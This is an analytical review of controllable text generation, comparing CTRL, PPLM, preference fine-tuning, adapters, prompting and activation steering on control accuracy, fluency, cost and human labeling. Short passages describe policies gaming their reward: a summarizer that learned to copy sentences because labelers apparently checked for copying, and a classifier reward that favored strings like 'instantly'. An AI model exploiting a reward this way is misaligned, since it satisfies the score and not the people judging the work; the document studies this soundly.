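PPLM's lead of more than 30 points over CTRL is not a fair measure of the two methods because PPLM wrote only about science, computers and space. These all count as Science/Technology, the topic on which every system did best. CTRL also covered Sports and Business.

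The codes chosen for CTRL probably lowered its score further. The testers used the Fitness code for the Sports topic, and the Finance and Legal codes for Business. A forum post about an exercise routine can fit the Fitness code without resembling sports news.

Switching the classifier from DistilBERT to DeBERTa raises the scores of PPLM and CAT-PAW by 13 to 14 points but lowers those of all the other systems. DeBERTa may apply the Science/Technology label too often, which would help systems that generate only science text and hurt those that also cover other subjects. If DeBERTa were the only classifier used, PPLM would rank first.

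An unsteered baseline would have made these scores easier to interpret. When all four topics are requested equally often, text that ignored the request would score 25%. The equivalent for PPLM is the share of ordinary GPT-2 text that the classifiers label Science/Technology. That share could be much higher, because the classifiers have no label for text outside the four topics.

Llama 2's weak result may be partly due to the prompt, which asked for a text with a "World" topic without explaining that this meant world news. Prior CTG and GeDi, by contrast, used models trained for exactly the four labels that the classifiers use.

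### Sentiment and topic together

Five systems also had to control sentiment and topic in the same text. Lorandi and Belz counted a text as correct only if it had both attributes, whereas earlier work usually averaged the two separate scores. In the table, each attribute is decided by a majority vote of the three classifiers. The figures in brackets come from tests of each attribute alone.

| System | Sentiment | Topic | Both correct |
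|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 85.5 (92.4) | 64.9 (82.7) | 53.9 |
| PPLM | 59.7 (73.2) | 86.6 (65.3) | 51.9 |
| Llama 2, zero-shot | 87.6 (89.1) | 55.7 (56.0) | 48.4 |
| Falcon, zero-shot | 67.9 (77.0) | 40.7 (46.8) | 29.3 |
| Multi CTG | 50.1 | 24.9 | 12.5 |

The paper's discussion describes PPLM as the best system, but its table shows Prior CTG ahead, both here and on the average of the two attributes (75.2% to 73.2%). The lead is small, but PPLM presumably again wrote only about science and technology, so even its second-place result may overstate how well it performed.

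An average over the two attributes doesn't show how often a system misses one of them. Prior CTG averaged 75.2%, but only 53.9% of its texts had both attributes. That is close to the product of the separate shares, 85.5% and 64.9%, which is 55.5%. The same calculation gives 51.7% for PPLM and 48.8% for Llama 2, also close to the measured values. Getting one attribute right therefore had little effect on the chance of getting the other right.

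Adding a second attribute also affected the systems differently. Prior CTG lost 18 points on topic. PPLM gained on topic, but its sentiment score fell to within ten points of an unsteered model's, perhaps because the topic gradients outweighed the sentiment gradients. Llama 2 lost almost nothing on either attribute, so its low joint score mainly reflects how weak it already was on topic.

Multi CTG, a relative of Prior CTG from the same research group, scored exactly at chance on sentiment (a half), topic (a quarter) and both together (an eighth). As with DExperts, this suggests that the requested attributes never influenced the text.

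### Fluency changes the order again

The systems with the strongest control over sentiment did not produce the most fluent text by the automatic measures. BOLT ranked first on both perplexity and SLOR, a fluency measure that adjusts for rare words, but its control was weak. On SLOR, where higher is better, zero-shot Llama 2 and PPLM followed with 12.9 each, while Prior CTG scored 12.0, GeDi 11.5 and DisCup 11.4. Llama 2 was also within two points of the best average for sentiment control.

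Zero-shot Falcon scored better than GeDi on SLOR (12.7 versus 11.5) but much worse on perplexity (1,911 versus 99).

The study's diversity scores are even harder to compare because the systems wrote texts of different lengths. The testers kept each system's original limit, which was 20 tokens for DExperts and 256 for CTRL. In the topic tests, CTRL had a Distinct-1 score of only 0.6%. Lorandi and Belz attribute this to its reliance on control codes, but its much longer texts would also lower the score.

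### New scores against the original ones

For six systems, the team could compare its results with published scores on the same prompts. Each original paper used one classifier, whereas the team averaged scores from three.

| System and attribute | Original score | 2026 score |
|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG, sentiment | 99.7 | 91.6 |
| Prior CTG, topic | 97.8 | 89.7 |
| DExperts, sentiment | 95.4 | 50.5 |
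| DisCup, sentiment | 94.3 | 92.2 |
| BOLT, sentiment | 80.1 | 64.9 |
| PPLM, sentiment | 78.8 | 82.2 |
| CAT-PAW, sentiment | 52.1 | 65.2 |
| CAT-PAW, topic | 49.1 | 76.5 |

Five of the eight scores fell, and the correlation between the old and new scores was 0.31. Lorandi and Belz take this as a sign that published claims may seriously misrepresent what systems can do. But much of the disagreement comes from DExperts. Without it, the correlation rises to 0.74, and of the remaining seven scores, four fell and three rose.

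The remaining results still support the study's case for shared testing. BOLT lost 15 points and CAT-PAW gained 27 on topic, changes large enough to reorder a ranking. The study's probable errors with DExperts and Multi CTG also show how easy it is to misconfigure someone else's system. Comparing each rerun with the original score and with the score expected by chance is an easy way to catch such errors.

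### Running time and memory

PPLM's gradient updates make it far slower than the other approaches. Liu and colleagues timed continuations of up to 20 tokens on one graphics processor. Unsteered GPT-2 took 0.09 seconds, GeDi 0.28 and DExperts 0.33. PPLM took 25.4 seconds, about 270 times as long as GPT-2.

The 2026 times are less directly comparable because the length limits differ and the two chat models ran on a different type of processor from the rest.

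| System | Length limit (tokens) | Seconds per sentiment text | Seconds per topic text | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DExperts | 20 | 0.19 | – | 9.2 |
| Prior CTG | 50 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 6.6 |
| DisCup | 20 | 0.50 | – | 5.0 |
| Llama 2, zero-shot | 100 | 1.91 | 1.92 | 137.9 |
| CTRL | 256 | – | 1.93 | 14.4 |
| GeDi | 100 | 2.84 | 3.15 | 9.4 |
| CAT-PAW | 50 | 14.69 | 12.09 | 3.0 |
| BOLT | 50 | 22.80 | – | 3.7 |
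| PPLM | 50 | 37.42 | 11.71 | 1.5 |

Assuming every text reached its length limit, PPLM took about 0.75 seconds per token for sentiment and GeDi about 0.03. GeDi also had much higher control scores, so PPLM's extra computation gave it no advantage on this test. PPLM's strength is its low memory requirement of 1.5 GB, about a tenth of CTRL's and roughly a ninetieth of Llama 2's.

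## What each method required from people

Besides running time and memory, a steering method requires people to specify the attribute, whether by labeling text, listing words or choosing between samples. CTRL and PPLM relied almost entirely on existing labels and lists, while preference fine-tuning needed new human judgments for every attribute.

| Method and attribute | New human input | Existing human input |
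|---|---|---|
| CTRL, all attributes | Choice of sources, and names for about fifty domain codes | Star ratings, subreddit names, web addresses |
| PPLM, topic | Choice of seven word lists | Word lists on an educational website |
| PPLM, sentiment | None | Crowdworkers' ratings of film-review sentences |
| PPLM, clickbait | None | A labeled clickbait dataset |
| Preference fine-tuning, each style | 5,000 four-way choices, written instructions, about 100 example judgments | None |
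| Preference fine-tuning, each summary task | 60,000 four-way choices, written instructions, about 100 example judgments | None |

The table covers only the human input that shaped the generated text. Dathathri and colleagues also collected about 12,000 human judgments, but used them all to evaluate PPLM and competing methods.

### Labels that came with the text

CTRL used labels that people had created for other purposes. Amazon customers chose the star ratings, and Reddit users chose which forum to post in. Keskar and colleagues had to decide which sources to include and what to call them.

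Some of CTRL's control codes have names that only loosely match the text they were trained on. The code for a forum of people who do not want children is "Alone", and the code for a forum of unpopular opinions is "Notion". CTRL learns what a code means from the posts that follow it, so a user who enters "Alone" hoping for a sad passage about solitude may get something else.

Star ratings are also an indirect label for sentiment, because they record what a customer thought of a product, which usually but not always matches the tone of the review.

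PPLM's word lists took even less work, since the team copied them from a website. Any oddities in the lists became part of the attribute model. For example, the military list contains "ordinance", a local law, where its author presumably meant "ordnance", or weapons.

### How readers rated the film reviews

PPLM's sentiment classifier learned from the SST-5 dataset, which Socher, Perelygin and colleagues introduced in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (2013) to study how the sentiment of a sentence builds up from its parts. They started with 10,662 excerpts from Rotten Tomatoes reviews, half labeled positive and half negative. Those labels came from the site's verdict on each film, "fresh" or "rotten".

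An excerpt's label did not always match its wording. In the paper's *Supplementary Material*, Socher, Perelygin and colleagues cite an excerpt that says the film "feels empty and unsatisfying" but had a positive label because the full review gave the film three stars out of five. A two-way label also hides differences in strength. "Light, cute and forgettable" counted as positive, as did a sentence that called a film one of the greatest family adventures ever.

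The team therefore collected new labels from readers. A program split the excerpts into 11,855 sentences and then into 215,154 distinct phrases. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, rated each phrase, for a total of about 645,000 ratings. They used a slider with 25 positions and seven marked points, from "very negative" to "very positive". The slider started at neutral, but workers had to click on it even to leave it there. In the instructions, the team told workers that the task was highly subjective and that there was generally no right answer.

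The average variance of the ratings was 9.7, or a standard deviation of about three positions. Neighboring marks were four positions apart, so workers typically differed by less than one mark. They rarely used the ends of the slider or the gaps between marks, so Socher and colleagues merged the ratings into five classes. PPLM steered toward the two outermost classes, very positive and very negative.

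These labels suit steering better than a critic's verdict does, because a user wants text that readers will find positive. PPLM needed no new labels here only because another team had collected these six years earlier. Steering toward an attribute without such a dataset would have required a word list or new labels.

### Hiring people to judge style

Ziegler and colleagues got their labels through Scale AI, a company that supplies human labelers. Labelers received short written instructions. For sentiment, they were to weigh the moods of the characters and narrator and any mood implied by the events. For descriptiveness, they were to judge how many physical details a continuation had and how vivid those details were.

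The instructions did not fully define either task, so the example judgments mattered too. The paper gives the number of these examples as about 100 in one place and about 50 in another.

Scale first taught the task to a few trusted labelers, who answered many questions. The questions that several of them agreed on became a benchmark. Scale then gave a larger group of freelancers a mix of benchmark and real questions, and removed the freelancers who did badly.

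The reported 5,000 choices understate the human work because they leave out the benchmark answers and everything from workers who failed. Ziegler and colleagues say this extra work can easily exceed the labels used in a short training run. One question in every twenty went to five people, so the 5,000 choices cover only about 4,200 different questions.

### Human choices against review labels

Amazon customers had already labeled a huge number of reviews, but Ziegler and colleagues found some evidence that collecting new human judgments was worthwhile. They used PPO to train one policy on 5,000 human choices and another on the Amazon-review classifier that had served as their simulated labeler. People then compared the two policies' continuations of 1,024 book excerpts. In 77% of cases, at least two of three labelers preferred the continuation from the policy trained on human choices.

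This is the most informative result about human input in the three original papers, because both policies were trained the same way. The gap is also far too large to be due to chance in which excerpts were chosen.

The review classifier probably still helped. Labelers preferred the human-trained policy to the base model 88% of the time (odds of about 7.3 to 1), but its odds against the classifier-trained policy were only 3.3 to 1. If preferences combine as the reward model's formula assumes, labelers would prefer the classifier-trained policy to the base model about 69% of the time (odds of 2.2 to 1). This is a rough estimate because the paper reports no direct comparison. It suggests that the existing review labels gave some control, but considerably less than new labels did.

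The test has an important confound, however, because the two rewards measured different things. The classifier had learned to predict whether a customer's review was favorable, whereas the labelers had instructions to choose the most "positive and happy" continuation of a story. A scene in which a lost child finds her mother is happy but doesn't resemble a favorable review. In the run without a KL penalty, the same classifier rewarded strings of words such as "instantly" and "easily", which sound more like praise for a product than like fiction.

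The experiment did not include a classifier trained on labels for happy fiction. Labelers could have marked continuations as happy or not, and PPO could have used the resulting score. If that policy had matched the one trained on choices, the 77% result would be due to labels that fit the task. A clear loss would instead be evidence that comparisons are a better form of label. A match seems more likely, because the reward model is also a scorer trained on labels that fit the task, and the two scorers would differ mainly in how people gave their answers.

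The scorers also differed in size. The review classifier was a 6-layer transformer, while the reward model started as a copy of a 36-layer GPT-2. A larger classifier might have done better with the same Amazon labels. The paper's main text doesn't give the size of the classifier-trained policy or its target divergence, and a difference in either could also have affected the result.

CTRL's rating codes and PPLM's film-review classifier reuse existing labels in much the same way, so the 77% figure is a reason for caution about them too. It doesn't measure how well either method performs, because neither was included.

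### How often people agreed

One problem with fresh human judgments is that people disagree. In a study by Ziegler and colleagues, two of the authors each answered the same 100 questions from each of two tasks, sentiment and summaries of Reddit posts. Five hired labelers had already answered these questions. The table shows how often two people picked the same text out of four, with the paper's margins of error.

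| Pair | Sentiment | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 25% | 25% |
| Two hired labelers | 38% ± 2 | 46% ± 2 |
| An author and a labeler | 44% ± 5 | 38% ± 5 |
| Two authors | 62% ± 5 | 61% ± 5 |

The paper's main text gives different figures for authors and labelers, 38% on sentiment and 46% on summaries. The table lists those figures for two labelers, so the main text probably quotes the wrong row.

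Some of this disagreement is unavoidable because all four texts came from the same model and were often about equally good. Even careful people who understood the task the same way would sometimes choose differently, and the authors, who wrote the task, disagreed nearly 40% of the time.

The middle row helps to show whether the labelers were merely inconsistent or had a different standard. Suppose that every question has one best answer, and that each person picks it with probability q and otherwise picks one of the other three at random. Two such people agree with probability

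q² + (1 − q)²/3

For sentiment, the labelers' 38% agreement rate with each other implies that q is 0.56, and the authors' 62% rate implies that it is 0.78. With these values, an author and a labeler should agree about 47% of the time, which is close to the measured 44%. The labelers seem to have had the same idea of happy text as the authors but applied it less reliably.

For summaries, the same calculation predicts 52% agreement, but the measured figure is only 38%. Labelers agreed with one another more often than with the authors, which suggests that they shared a standard the authors did not, though the calculation is crude and the sample is small. A shared standard matters for training because the reward model learns it. Random errors, by contrast, tend to cancel out over thousands of choices, which is how labels with only 38% agreement could still produce a policy that people strongly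 preferred.

### The model that learned to copy

For their summarization experiments, Ziegler and colleagues collected up to 60,000 human choices for each of two datasets, one of Reddit posts and one of news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. For each choice, a labeler picked the best of four summaries. The instructions were to mark down summaries with information that wasn't in the text, and they included nothing about copying.

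The resulting policies mostly copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit and 98% of the time for news. The network's design did not favor copying, so the behavior came from the labels and the training.

The policies copied selectively. The news policy began its summary with the article's first three words 78% of the time, but only 1.4% of the time when the article opened with a label such as "Winner:". It had either learned to skip introductions or kept that behavior from the base model, which also rarely copied them.

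After training on 60,000 human choices, the policy wrote summaries that labelers preferred to ones written by people for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. Yet labelers preferred a program that simply copies the first three sentences, and needs no training, to the policy by 55% to 45% on Reddit and 60% to 40% on news.

Copying helps accuracy, because a sentence lifted from an article is usually still true. In a check of 30 summaries from each dataset, 26 of the Reddit policy's and 29 of the news policy's were accurate, compared with 6 of 30 on each dataset for the base model. Policies that started from a model already trained to imitate human summaries copied far less, but only 11 of their Reddit summaries and 20 of their news summaries were accurate. They paraphrased badly, often by swapping names.

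Labelers preferred copied text to summaries written by people, and accuracy doesn't easily explain why. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labelers checked for copied text as a shortcut. Checking whether a sentence appears in the article is much faster than judging whether a paraphrase is fair, and labelers paid per answer earn more by working fast. The team's 500-token limit on each text may also have contributed. A human summary of a longer article could mention facts from the missing part, which would look invented to a labeler who saw only the shortened version.

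The same thing could happen with style. Labelers who hurry through a sentiment task might look for a smile or the word "happy", and a policy would learn to produce them. The smiling characters in the sentiment policy's samples are consistent with this.

### Checking labelers while the policy changes

Online collection, in which people judge text from the current policy during training, made such habits harder to catch. Labelers had to supply labels quickly at first and more slowly later, so three quarters of the new labels had arrived by halfway through the run. Training paused if labelers fell behind.

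Quality control depended on the benchmark questions, which contained text from the base model. At the start of a run, labelers could not tell them apart from the real questions. These checks became less reliable as training went on, because the policy's text began to look different from the base model's and an attentive labeler could have noticed which questions were checks.

Quality control was also slow. By the time Scale identified a poor labeler, some of that person's choices might already have trained the reward model, and the policy might have learned from its scores. Ziegler and colleagues often discovered a drop in quality only after a run had ended, which they say is why they failed to detect and penalize labelers' habit of checking for copying.

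Online collection also combined labeling, reward-model training and PPO in a single program, so a bug in one part stopped all three. The team often had to switch back to offline training to find a bug.

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" still describes online data collection as worth the extra trouble for summaries. When each policy was trained on 60,000 human choices, labelers preferred the online policy to the offline one 64% of the time on Reddit and 65% on news, though the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit. Online collection brought no clear gain for the style tasks.

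"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" proposes working in batches, as a compromise between collecting all the labels before training and collecting them continuously during it. People label text from the base model, the team trains a reward model and then a policy, and people label text from that policy before the next round. Each batch can take days, which leaves time to check the labels before training on them.

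"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" suggests giving labelers an easier task than choosing between summaries, such as describing what is wrong with a single summary or correcting it. A labeler who must choose between a summary with a factual error and one that misses the main point has to decide which fault is worse, and honest people will disagree.

### Attributes that people recognize but can't define

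The amount of new human input a project needs depends on the attribute being controlled as well as the method. Topics are easiest, because people already sort text by subject on forums and in newspapers. Sentiment is nearly as easy for reviews, because the writer adds a rating.

No website asks its users to rate passages for vividness, and simple rules measure it poorly. A program that counts adjectives, for instance, would give a high score to a list of dull ones. But most people can read four continuations and say which describes the scene most vividly. Ziegler and colleagues aimed their method at cases like this, where no suitable dataset exists and a programmed score would miss what people care about.

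Happy fiction falls in between. Labels exist for something similar, and the 77% test shows that the difference can matter.

Once people have made their choices, any of the three methods could use them. The need for labeling therefore depends partly on the attribute, and it seems specific to preference fine-tuning only because the team using that method chose attributes without suitable labels.

### Letting a model write the labels

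A model can also replace human labelers. In the film-review test of DPO, a sentiment classifier ranked all 100,000 continuations. Such labels are inexpensive and perfectly consistent.

Because classifiers are consistent, one that misjudges some kind of text will do so every time, and collecting more of its labels won't correct the error. In the 2019 comparison, a classifier counted far more of the preference-tuned model's texts as positive than people did. In the 77% test, the policy trained on a classifier's judgments lost clearly when people judged the results.

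Those classifiers were trained on reviews and could not follow instructions. A chat model could be given the labelers' exact wording and example judgments, then asked to choose among the same four continuations. That would remove the main confound of the 77% test, since the model would at least be answering the same question as the labelers.

The agreement figures are a benchmark for such a substitute. On sentiment, a chat model that matched the authors' choices more than 44% of the time would do better than a typical hired labeler, and one that matched them about 62% of the time would do as well as another author. But agreement on the base model's text isn't enough, because training will push the policy toward whatever the judge overrates. People would still need to compare the finished policies, as they did in the 77% test, and read a sample of the output for shortcuts like copying.

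## Changing and combining attributes, and what that costs

A user who can control one attribute may then want to control a different one, strengthen the effect, or combine two attributes in the same text. Each of the 2019 methods makes some of these changes easy and others difficult.

| Method | New attribute | Stronger effect | Two attributes at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | A code from training, or more training | No setting | Two codes together, with uncertain results |
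| PPLM | A word list or small classifier | A larger step size α | The sum of two attribute scores |
| Preference-tuned GPT-2 | New human choices and a new training run | A new run with a higher KL target | A new run with a reward that covers both |

A user can switch between CTRL's fifty or so domain codes by changing one word. Attributes those codes don't cover need more training, as in Schiller and colleagues' work on arguments. Review ratings offer several grades of sentiment, but a user who finds "Rating: 5.0" too mild has no stronger setting to choose.

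PPLM can use a new word list immediately, and the step size α sets how strongly it steers the text, within limits. Madotto, Ishii and colleagues ran PPLM on DialoGPT, a chat model trained on 147 million Reddit conversations, in *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models* (2020). Replies lost fluency once both α and the number of updates passed a certain point. Fewer settings produced good negative replies than good positive ones, probably because DialoGPT's replies were already fairly positive.

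The KL target used in training determines how strongly the preference-tuned GPT-2 is steered. Someone who wants milder text has to train another policy, although they could reuse the same reward model. A new attribute requires both a new reward model and a new policy.

### Adding two attribute scores

To combine attributes a₁ and a₂, PPLM follows the gradient of

log p(a₁ | x) + log p(a₂ | x)

This is the right sum under Bayes' rule if, for any given text, having one attribute doesn't change the chance of having the other.

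Because the probabilities are summed as logarithms, the same increase counts for more when an attribute's probability is low. Raising a probability from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.69 to the sum, while raising one from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.12. This helps to balance two classifiers, but it can let a word list dominate a classifier. The listed words may have a total probability of 0.02, which leaves far more room to raise the sum than a sentiment score of 0.5 does. This may be why PPLM's control of sentiment fell close to chance in the 2026 comparison when it also had to control the topic.

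### Paying once or paying for every token

| Method | Computing before use | Computing during generation |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL | Two weeks on 256 TPU cores | Normal |
| PPLM | None, or a small classifier | 3 to 10 extra forward and backward passes per token |
| Preference-tuned GPT-2 | 2 million training continuations | Normal |

CTRL trained for two weeks on 256 cores of TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, or about 86,000 core-hours. That run covered the language model itself as well as all of its control codes. PPLM and preference fine-tuning both started from a GPT-2 model that OpenAI had already trained.

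A rough calculation shows when preference fine-tuning takes less compute than PPLM. Suppose both use a network of the same size, and count a forward pass over one token as one unit. A backward pass takes about two units by a common rule of thumb. PPLM's ten updates for sentiment then add about 30 units to every token.

The estimate for the policy assumes openings of 48 tokens and continuations of 24, or 72 tokens in all. The program runs the policy once to write the text, the reward model once to score it, and the base model once for the KL penalty, each at one unit of compute per token. It then trains on the text four times at three units per token. The total is 15 units per token, or 1,080 per continuation, so 2 million continuations take 2.16 billion units.

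Dividing 2.16 billion by 30 gives a break-even point of 72 million tokens, or 720,000 passages of 100 tokens. A user who needs fewer passages would use less compute with PPLM. With three updates per token, as for topics, the break-even point rises to 2.4 million passages. If PPLM instead makes ten attempts at each passage and keeps the best, as in the 2019 tests, the break-even point falls from 720,000 passages to about 70,000.

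The calculation leaves out labeling, training the reward model and failed runs, all of which count against preference fine-tuning. It also leaves out waiting time, which counts against PPLM because a chat system can't keep someone waiting half a minute for each reply, however few replies it writes.

### Moving the cost into adapters

Madotto and Dathathri, who had both helped develop PPLM, wanted to avoid this delay in chat. They used PPLM to generate example replies, then trained a small add-on to imitate them.

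The add-on is a residual adapter, a pair of small weight matrices after each layer of the transformer. If h is the layer's output for a token, the adapter computes

Adapter(h) = h + ReLU( LN(h) · W_E ) · W_D

LN rescales the numbers in h, W_E compresses them into a shorter list, ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and W_D expands the list to its original length. Training changes only W_E and W_D, leaving DialoGPT's weights fixed. Each attribute's adapter adds less than 1.5% to the number of weights, so 60 adapters take up less space than a second copy of the model, whereas 60 preference-tuned policies would take 60 full copies.

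The team had 1,100 conversation openings and used 80% of them to train the adapters. For the remaining openings, the table gives the percentage of replies that a separate classifier judged to have the attribute.

| Attribute | PPLM | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 75.1 | 93.0 |
| Negative | 51.7 | 73.1 |
| Business | 47.3 | 68.7 |
| Science/Technology | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| Sport | 59.2 | 83.1 |

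The adapters did better than PPLM, the method that produced their training data. A likely reason is that they were trained only on selected PPLM replies. For each reply, the program generated ten candidates and kept the one that the attribute model scored highest. It then chose the adapters' own replies from ten candidates in the same way.

Human judges also found that the adapters' replies fit the attribute better than PPLM's, and saw no clear difference in how human the two sets of replies seemed. But the adapters' replies were less varied, with Distinct-1 falling from 0.24 to 0.17. Madotto and colleagues noticed that negative replies relied heavily on words such as "horrible" and "worst".

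On one graphics processor, PPLM took 148.5 seconds per token and the adapters took 0.123, a ratio of about 1,200. The PPLM figure is more than a hundred times what Liu and colleagues' later timing implies, so the settings must have differed a good deal. With either timing, an adapter soon saves more computing than it took to prepare. If PPLM wrote one training reply for each opening, that preparation took as much computing as about 880 PPLM replies, plus a short training run. A busy chat system would save that much within a day.

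Adapters are less flexible than PPLM because the training replies fix the steering strength in advance, and each new attribute needs its own set of replies.

### A written request in place of a code

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) avoided the limit of one attribute per model. They built InstructGPT from GPT-3, OpenAI's successor to GPT-2. They first trained GPT-3 on answers people had written, then fine-tuned it on human preferences with a reward model and PPO, much as Ziegler and colleagues had done.

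The important change was in the opening x. In the 2019 style experiments, x was an excerpt from a book, and only the labelers' instructions mentioned happy text. In InstructGPT's training, x was a request, and labelers judged how well each answer y fulfilled it. Because the reward r(x, y) now depended on the request, a cheerful answer could earn a high reward after one request and a low reward after another, so a single policy could learn to write both cheerful and gloomy text.

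A written request steers the text as a control code does, but the user isn't limited to a fixed list of attributes. They can ask for one that nobody ever labeled, such as the tone of a tired ship's captain. They can switch attributes by writing a new request, or combine them by naming several in one request. Neither requires backward passes during generation.

The strength of an attribute is less certain, because "slightly more formal" has no fixed meaning and labelers who rank answers don't measure formality on a scale. Labelers' general preferences may also affect the text in ways the user didn't ask for. If they usually like polite, upbeat answers, training will favor those even when the user requests something else.

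### Hitting the requested attribute

Prompts usually produce the requested attribute, at least when it is close to how chat models already write. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) reports average scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for nine models prompted for one attribute at a time. The averages were 99.2 for formal text and 98.2 for serious text, but 83.9 for humor and 41.5 for informal text.

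The paper also tested two forms of activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations during generation. They scored only 48.1 and 15.4 on informal text, so the difficulty seems to come partly from the attribute, or from how the test measures it, and not only from prompting.

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts with activation steering on three 2024 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The targets covered sentiment, personality and features of language, each at three levels of detail. For enthusiasm, the broadest target was simply high enthusiasm, the middle one was a celebratory manner, and the narrowest was the word "hooray". OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini rated the replies from 0 to 4.

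At the broadest level of sentiment, a plain instruction raised the rating for the target from 0.9–1.4 to 2.7–3.1, depending on the model. Activation steering sometimes did better. On Gemma 2, its strongest version reached 3.27, compared with 2.87 for the instruction.

Prompts worked far better than activation steering at the narrowest level. Averaged over the three domains, Gemma 2's combined rating for target, relevance and fluency stayed near 3 with prompts, but was 0.05, 0.07 and 1.72 with the three versions of activation steering. A steering vector can make text more enthusiastic in general, but it rarely makes the model write a particular word.

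### Hitting the requested amount

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) separates two ways a model can miss a requested amount. Either no prompt produces that amount, or the model is poorly calibrated, meaning that some prompt produces the amount but the prompt that names it does not.

To test the first possibility, they calculate how many outputs to sample. With N possible levels, the number must be at least

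max( N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p) )

where p is the smallest share of outputs worth detecting and δ is the accepted risk of missing a level that common. For ten levels of formality, with p and δ both at 0.05, the answer is 104 outputs. If none of them reaches a given level, that level is rare or impossible for prompts of the kind tested. Cheng and colleagues conclude that current language and image models are seldom fully controllable, even on simple tasks.

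Calibration is also weak. In *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) put settings such as "formality: 2/7" in prompts for Qwen3-8B, an open model from 2025. GPT-5-mini rated the strength of each attribute in the output from 1 to 7. Each extra point requested raised the rating by 0.32 points rather than 1, so moving from the lowest setting to the highest raised it by about 2 points instead of 6.

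Specifying sentiment in words was no more precise than using numbers in an experiment from *SENSESHIFT* (2026). *SENSESHIFT* asked GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, for positive, neutral and negative story endings, with and without the word "very". Adding "very" made little difference to the endings' scores from an automatic sentiment scorer. The endings also leaned positive, even in response to requests for negative ones, and rarely came near either extreme.

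Zhang and colleagues instead gave users a slider that sets how strongly a written request affects the text. It works like the guidance factor that Fan and colleagues used with topic labels. At each token, the program computes how much the request changes each word's log-probability and multiplies that change by the slider's value, λ. If the request doubles a word's probability, λ = 2 quadruples it, before the program rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

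The slider raised the slope from 0.32 to 0.61. Its effect leveled off at a λ of about 3.3, so the team capped λ at 3. The ratings are a rough guide, since GPT-5-mini agreed only moderately with people. In a study, 12 people used either the sliders or ordinary prompts to reproduce target texts, each with four required properties. On average, they achieved 3.61 of the four properties with the sliders and 3.31 with ordinary prompts.

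Adjustable steering strength also brings back the tradeoff between control and fluency. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), 190 people gave more than 7,000 ratings to text generated with activation steering. For five of the six emotions tested, they saw more of the intended emotion as the strength increased, but the text became harder to understand at high strength.

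### What else changes

Asking a model to change one property of a text often changes others. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measured these side effects by asking models to rewrite existing texts. They scored reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length with fixed formulas instead of using a model as judge. The scores are scaled so that typical texts fall between 0 and 1 on each property, and a request is treated as a move from one set of scores to another.

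Suppose a user asks for a text to become harder to read by 0.4, with its formality unchanged. The rewrite is harder by 0.3 but also more formal by 0.3. Chang and colleagues would describe the result with three numbers:

- The steering error is the distance between the result and the target, √(0.1² + 0.3²), or 0.32.
- Miscalibration is the shortfall as a share of the request, 0.1/0.4, or 0.25.
- Orthogonality is the unwanted movement as a share of all movement, 0.3/√(0.3² + 0.3²), or 0.71.

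That last value is typical of the results. The best model on this measure, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, had a median orthogonality of 0.718. Larger models came closer to the requested amount but had nearly the same side effects. The lowest median steering error for a single attempt was 0.429, from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. Choosing targets at random would give 0.770.

Many side effects follow patterns in ordinary writing. Difficult texts are often formal, and when prompted only for a more difficult text, Llama 3.3 usually made it more formal too. Requests that went against the pattern, such as more difficult but less formal, had a steering error of 0.535, compared with 0.404 for requests that went with it. CTRL's review codes had the same weakness.

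Telling the model to change nothing else did not solve the problem. Reranking helped more. With four attempts, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 reached an error of 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's error with one attempt. But each doubling of the number of attempts lowered the error by at most 0.031.

The team also fine-tuned the small Llama with reinforcement learning, using the steering error as a penalty. This test covered only reading difficulty and formality, with one requested change at a time. All values in the table are averages, and lower is better.

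| Version | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Fine-tuned on steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Fine-tuned on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Fine-tuned on orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Fine-tuning on the full error brought the text much closer to the requested level but barely changed the side effects. Their low starting value is partly misleading, because the original model copied the source text in 13% of cases, and a copy has no side effects but doesn't fulfill the request. The model stopped copying after fine-tuning.

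The last two rows show why the reward has to cover both kinds of error. The other property drifted when a model was rewarded only for reaching the requested level, and a model rewarded only for avoiding side effects missed that level by more than before.

### Two attributes in one prompt

Asking for two attributes in one prompt is easy, but each may weaken control over the other. *From Instruction to Output* (2026), a survey of prompting, describes controlling one aspect of style as manageable but combining several as a continuing problem, because the output tends to favor one attribute over another.

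Labroo, Sheth and colleagues measured the loss in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026). They asked models for texts with five levels of an attribute, from 0 to 4, and had GPT-4.1 rank the texts by comparing them in pairs. The correlation between this ranking and the requested order is 1 if they match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. The researchers then repeated the test with a second attribute in the prompt, set to a random level each time. The table gives the results for stories by two models from 2025.

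| Attribute (second attribute) | Gemma 3 12B, alone | With second | Qwen3 14B, alone | With second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humor (persuasiveness) | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Persuasiveness (humor) | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Clarity (politeness) | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
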